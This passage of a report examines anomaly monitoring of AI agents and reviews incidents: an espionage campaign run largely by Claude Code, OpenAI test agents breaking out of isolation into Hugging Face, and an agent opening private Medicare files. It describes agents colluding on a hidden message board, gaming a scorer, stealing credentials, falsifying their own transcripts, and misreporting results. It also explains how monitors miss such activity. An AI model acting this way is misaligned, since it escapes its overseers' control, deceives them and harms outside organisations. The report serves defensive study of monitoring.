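Estimating an agent's baseline from only a few days of data leads to more false alerts. A rough calculation, assuming daily counts follow a normal distribution, shows the size of the effect. If the mean and standard deviation are known exactly, a threshold four standard deviations above the mean flags 0.0032% of harmless days. If they are estimated from 14 days of data, the expected rate rises to about 0.1%, or 30 times as much. For 12,000 new agents, that would mean 12 false alerts a day instead of about one every two or three days. With 60 days of data, the rate would still be about three times the intended one.

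An administrator could take an agent's baseline from other copies of the same agent, much as Microsoft compares employees with their peers. This works only if the copies do similar jobs. Two copies of a general-purpose agent, one in accounts and one in marketing, might have little in common.

An update can make an agent's baseline wrong overnight. Going by Ma and colleagues' test, a company that switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would see its agent's tool calls more than double with no change in the work. The resulting false alerts would at least show that the baseline was out of date. A switch in the other direction would leave the threshold far too high, with no burst of false alerts to warn anyone. The number of database queries would change by only about a tenth, so a baseline that counts queries would stay more accurate than one that counts tool calls.

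Changing the instructions can have a similar effect, as it did on o4-mini's web searches. Salesforce's guide suggests resetting a person's baseline when their role changes. An administrator could do the same for an agent after each update, but with monthly updates and a 14-day learning period, the agent would have no reliable baseline almost half the time.

A developer could instead run a fixed set of tasks on the old and new versions and adjust the threshold by the difference. Abbasi and colleagues tried something similar for agents in an unfamiliar field, using 200 unlabeled traces to restore the detectors' usual alert rate. The false alarm rate of the detector that used tool counts had risen to 50–72%, and recalibration lowered it to 22–31%. But the recalibrated detector that used tool order caught only 12–27% of attacks, assuming a 2% attack rate. A new field with entirely new tools is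 a larger change than most updates, so these results are probably near the worst case. Even so, an administrator who brings the number of alerts back to normal may not have restored detection.

Per-agent baselines can also miss work that an agent delegates to sub-agents. Suppose an agent divides 600 file reads equally among ten sub-agents, each with a threshold of 100. Each sub-agent makes only 60 reads, so none exceeds its limit, and if they exist only for that task, none has a baseline. A monitor would need to add up the reads by original task, so the log must record the same task number at every handover.

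Google Cloud has a detector for unusual chains of delegation, in which one service account uses another's permissions, sometimes through several steps. The detector could reveal an agent gaining access through an unexpected route, but it doesn't add up how much data the whole chain read.

### What to check besides volume

Some harmful acts involve very little activity. An agent may change a supplier's bank account number with one database write, whether or not the request is genuine. Detecting a harmful change requires knowing what the agent did, in what order, for whom, and where the data went.

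Taking the order of calls into account improved results in the AgentDrift tests. A payment made after looking up an invoice may be routine, but a payment made after reading a web page may mean the agent followed instructions planted on the page. *TraceAegis* (2025) checks whether stable sequences of an agent's actions meet set conditions, and it detected anomalies better than several general language models. This approach suits agents with fixed procedures, such as the clinic triage agent in the paper's tests. An agent that explores in a different order each time would have fewer stable sequences to check.

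Monitoring can use the sensitivity of the data to distinguish sessions with the same count. In an invented example from Salesforce's guide, an employee named Emma Martin usually views 99 rows a day, then views 4,151 in one day, more than 111 standard deviations above her mean. The guide adds separate alerts because she switched from listing her own contacts to listing everyone's and opened a type of record she had never used. Those alerts could still appear if she viewed only 100 rows. With an agent, however, harmless exploration could trigger the same alerts, so a rule about customers' bank details would be more useful than one about any new table.

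A monitor can also compare an agent's actions with its assigned task, as AlignmentCheck does. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes policies that check whether actions match the user's intent. Such a check can catch a single wrong payment, but the monitor needs a record of the user's request, which Salesforce's detector doesn't have. The check also can't detect a thief who signs in as the user and asks the agent for the data, because the agent's actions match the request.

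Where an agent sends data is often clearer evidence of misuse than how many reads it makes. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists high-severity alerts for agents that copy database contents to storage outside the company or to a public location. An agent that reads 400 invoices to find 25 would not trigger these alerts if the results stayed inside the company. Google rates some activity that could be exploration as low severity, such as an agent looking up its own permissions when it is allowed to. Destination alerts are less useful for agents that legitimately send data out, such as one that e-mails customers, and they miss damage done inside the company.

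Using one kind of evidence to check another can reduce false alerts considerably. For example, AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 could review only the sessions flagged by the detector that uses the order of tools. If their errors on AgentDrift were independent, the false alarm rate would fall to 1.0%. At a 2% attack rate, about 54% of alerts would be real, compared with 24% and 7% for the two separately. The pair would catch only 58% of attacks, though, and if attackers hijacked 0.1% of sessions, only about 5% of the combined alerts would be real. Their errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a harmless session with an odd request may trigger false alarms from both.

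## Intrusions carried out by AI agents

The password thieves described earlier only used an agent's name, but in three cases from 2025 and 2026, real agents gained access to systems or files they had no right to use. The volume of the agents' activity helped expose some of it but did not prevent the most serious intrusion, and the people responsible took hours or days to respond.

### An espionage campaign at several requests a second

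In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code, the company's software agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps.

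Anthropic describes the peak as thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations a second. A shorter Anthropic post with the same title originally gave the rate as thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day, 14 November, to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original wording had overstated the rate by a factor of hundreds.

Even the corrected rate is hard to compare with other figures, because Anthropic does not say whether it counted requests to the model, tool calls or requests to the targets' systems. The group also attacked several targets at once. If three operations a second were split equally among ten targets, each would receive one about every three seconds. That is close to the median delay of four seconds between agents' queries at MotherDuck, so the activity at a single target might be no faster than a harmless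 agent's.

Anthropic could see the activity against all the targets together. The operators had presented their requests as legitimate security testing, and each task looked harmless by itself. According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. The volume of requests over time probably helped expose the campaign, but Anthropic does not say whether a request count triggered the alert. It gives no start date, so the delay before detection is unknown.

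The volume was more clearly useful in the investigation, where Anthropic used the speed and number of requests to work out that Claude was acting largely on its own. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to an operator. This imbalance would be a poor trigger for alerts, because it also appears when an agent harmlessly retrieves more data than it needs, as in the invoice example.

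The amount of activity also didn't show how much the attackers had achieved. Claude sometimes claimed that passwords worked when they didn't, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without some of the usual safeguards and intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

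The agents found a way to communicate through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

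Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later account, which describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and that finding the answers was a lesser goal.

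OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using a message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run. OpenAI does not explain this advice. Hacking tests normally produce activity that looks like hacking, so the staff may have assumed that the test fully explained the alert.

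The volume of agent activity exposed the misuse a week later, when it made the package service unavailable late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found that agents had held administrator control of the service since 26 June. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

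The break-in had therefore gone on for eight days when the outage revealed it, and it had not prompted OpenAI to stop the tests for good. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board at the time or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

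### From the break-in to OpenAI's discovery

The timeline below combines OpenAI's record with METR's report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC, and the last column gives each time relative to the first command agents ran on Hugging Face's machines.

| Date | Event | Time since first command |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face system returns internal information to an agent | 11.5 hours before |
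| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine | 0 |
| Early 12 July | Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of machines | Under 13 hours |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access | 33 to 56 hours |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | About 5 days |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data | About 6 days |
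| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems | Almost 8 days |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 8 days |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 8 to 9 days |

Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert on 19 July by making unusual calls related to identities and permissions. This activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI does not specify whether the number of calls or their type was unusual.

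OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that the company had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail in the story. OpenAI's monitoring had led its staff to the files, but they needed Hugging Face's answer to connect the two cases.

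### One action every eleven seconds

Hugging Face detected the attack by correlating several security signals, which its anomaly detection sorts using a language model. The company does not mention volume as a reason it noticed the attack.

The attack was not especially large by web traffic standards. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of reconstructed actions for each day.

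| Day | Actions | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 23 seconds |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 76 seconds |

The figures for 9 and 10 July cover preparation before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Even on 11 July, the whole group averaged one action every 11 seconds, slower than a single agent usually queries a database at MotherDuck. The harmless personal agent at the phone company sent 19,000 to 32,000 requests a day. These comparisons are rough, because one action can cause several backend requests and the attack probably came in bursts. They still suggest that a threshold on total traffic would have been unlikely to separate the attack from ordinary use.

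METR found that many agents' runs ended together around the start of 12 July, including those of the agents that had coordinated the attack. It could not establish why, so the fall in activity that day is not good evidence that defenders were slowing the attack.

On OpenAI's side, the apparent volume depends on whether one counts messages and files or entries in the package service. The 70,000 messages and files average about 58 per agent over roughly five days. But the agents split each file into many pieces, so the service held about 1.2 million entries for the same material, or 1,000 per agent. The part of the service the agents used held about 20 million entries in total.

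From a sample of the other 18.8 million entries, METR estimated that more than 90% related to cheating on security tests and less than 5% looked like ordinary use of the service. A baseline learned from this traffic would have included misuse as normal activity, an extreme case of masking. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the service, so a monitor that counted activity per account would have combined them.

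In its account, OpenAI lists no alert between 8 July, when the agents set up their new board, and 19 July. It does not say whether anyone was monitoring the volume of entries, so it is unclear whether volume hid the attack. High volume exposed the earlier misuse by causing an outage, but once the rebuilt service could handle the load, heavy activity continued for 11 days.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises companies to watch for machine accounts that behave like a very fast and tireless person. This would help with an account that normally does little, but it would be less useful on a service that thousands of agents use day and night, because harmless accounts there behave the same way.

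### Files on an Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

OpenAI found out in August, after 44 to 74 days depending on the exact day, and told the government 10 to 40 days later. Detection could therefore have been the longest delay, but a good part of the total delay may have come after OpenAI knew.

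These dates do not show how many requests the agent made or how the access was discovered, so there is no basis for saying that volume played any part in exposing or hiding it. Opening even a few private files can be serious. If the agent opened five in an hour, for instance, it would not have set off even the strict Palo Alto Networks alert for more than 20.

### Minutes of review and hours of machine work

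In the espionage campaign, people spent little time on each attack. Anthropic gives two examples of how the work was divided.

| Stage of the attack | Claude's work | Operator's review |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If short jobs got short reviews and long jobs got long ones, the operator was working for about 3% to 5% of the time. Anthropic estimates that each attack needed perhaps four to six important human decisions. An operator could supervise several attacks at once because they spent most of the time waiting for Claude.

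The agents keep working while defenders decide what to do. At Hugging Face, agents went from their first command to administrator-level access in under 13 hours. Salesforce's detector, which takes 12 to 24 hours to report on a session, would have produced its first result at about the time the agents gained that access, or later. The agents also changed plans quickly. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack soon after it began.

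The attack also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week. This suggests that slow alerts may have added to the delay, though the company does not say how long its staff took to see the first signal.

According to OpenAI's record of 19 July, responders began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. By 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents had already used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. They had also taken control of an underlying machine before responders began stopping the tests.

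OpenAI has since set shorter targets. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. If OpenAI had met both targets on 19 July, it would have paused the tests by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

When staff are unsure, they now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule causes more interruptions from false alerts. If OpenAI ran 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would have 30 false alerts to settle, or 15 hours of work if each took the full half hour. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

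The new monitors read the agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the judgement after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false alarm rate. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do in June.

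### How investigators read the logs

All the investigators used language models to analyse the logs. Anthropic's team relied heavily on Claude during its ten-day investigation of the espionage campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. A person spending one minute on each would need about 290 hours, or 37 eight-hour days, to read them all before trying to connect them. The company used AI agents to reconstruct the sequence, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. It says this took hours instead of days.

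Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the vendors' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching an outside company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

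METR had much more to read, with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work in addition to the message board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged five million, a figure made up for illustration, together they would contain 6.5 billion tokens, which would take a person reading full-time nearly 190 years. A model could read them once in about 16 minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest rate OpenAI allowed METR.

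METR's three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the reading. That is roughly $300 per transcript, excluding the cost of analysing the board. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the researchers could check thoroughly.

The researchers found that one AI agent had mistakenly left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another had reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make misconduct seem more innocent. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had given a misleading account. The researchers found no specific case of lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed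 one.

The researchers tested how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because parts of many transcripts were missing. With a sample of 100, an estimate near 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR's hourly counts are approximate and rely on estimated times. METR checked its estimation method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

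METR found that agents had falsified the record of a command or its result in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The cases it found were small tests, and it could not rule out more skilful ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different runs or different logs, but neither METR nor OpenAI explains the difference. To count an agent's actions reliably, investigators would have to compare its transcript with logs on systems that the agent could not alter.
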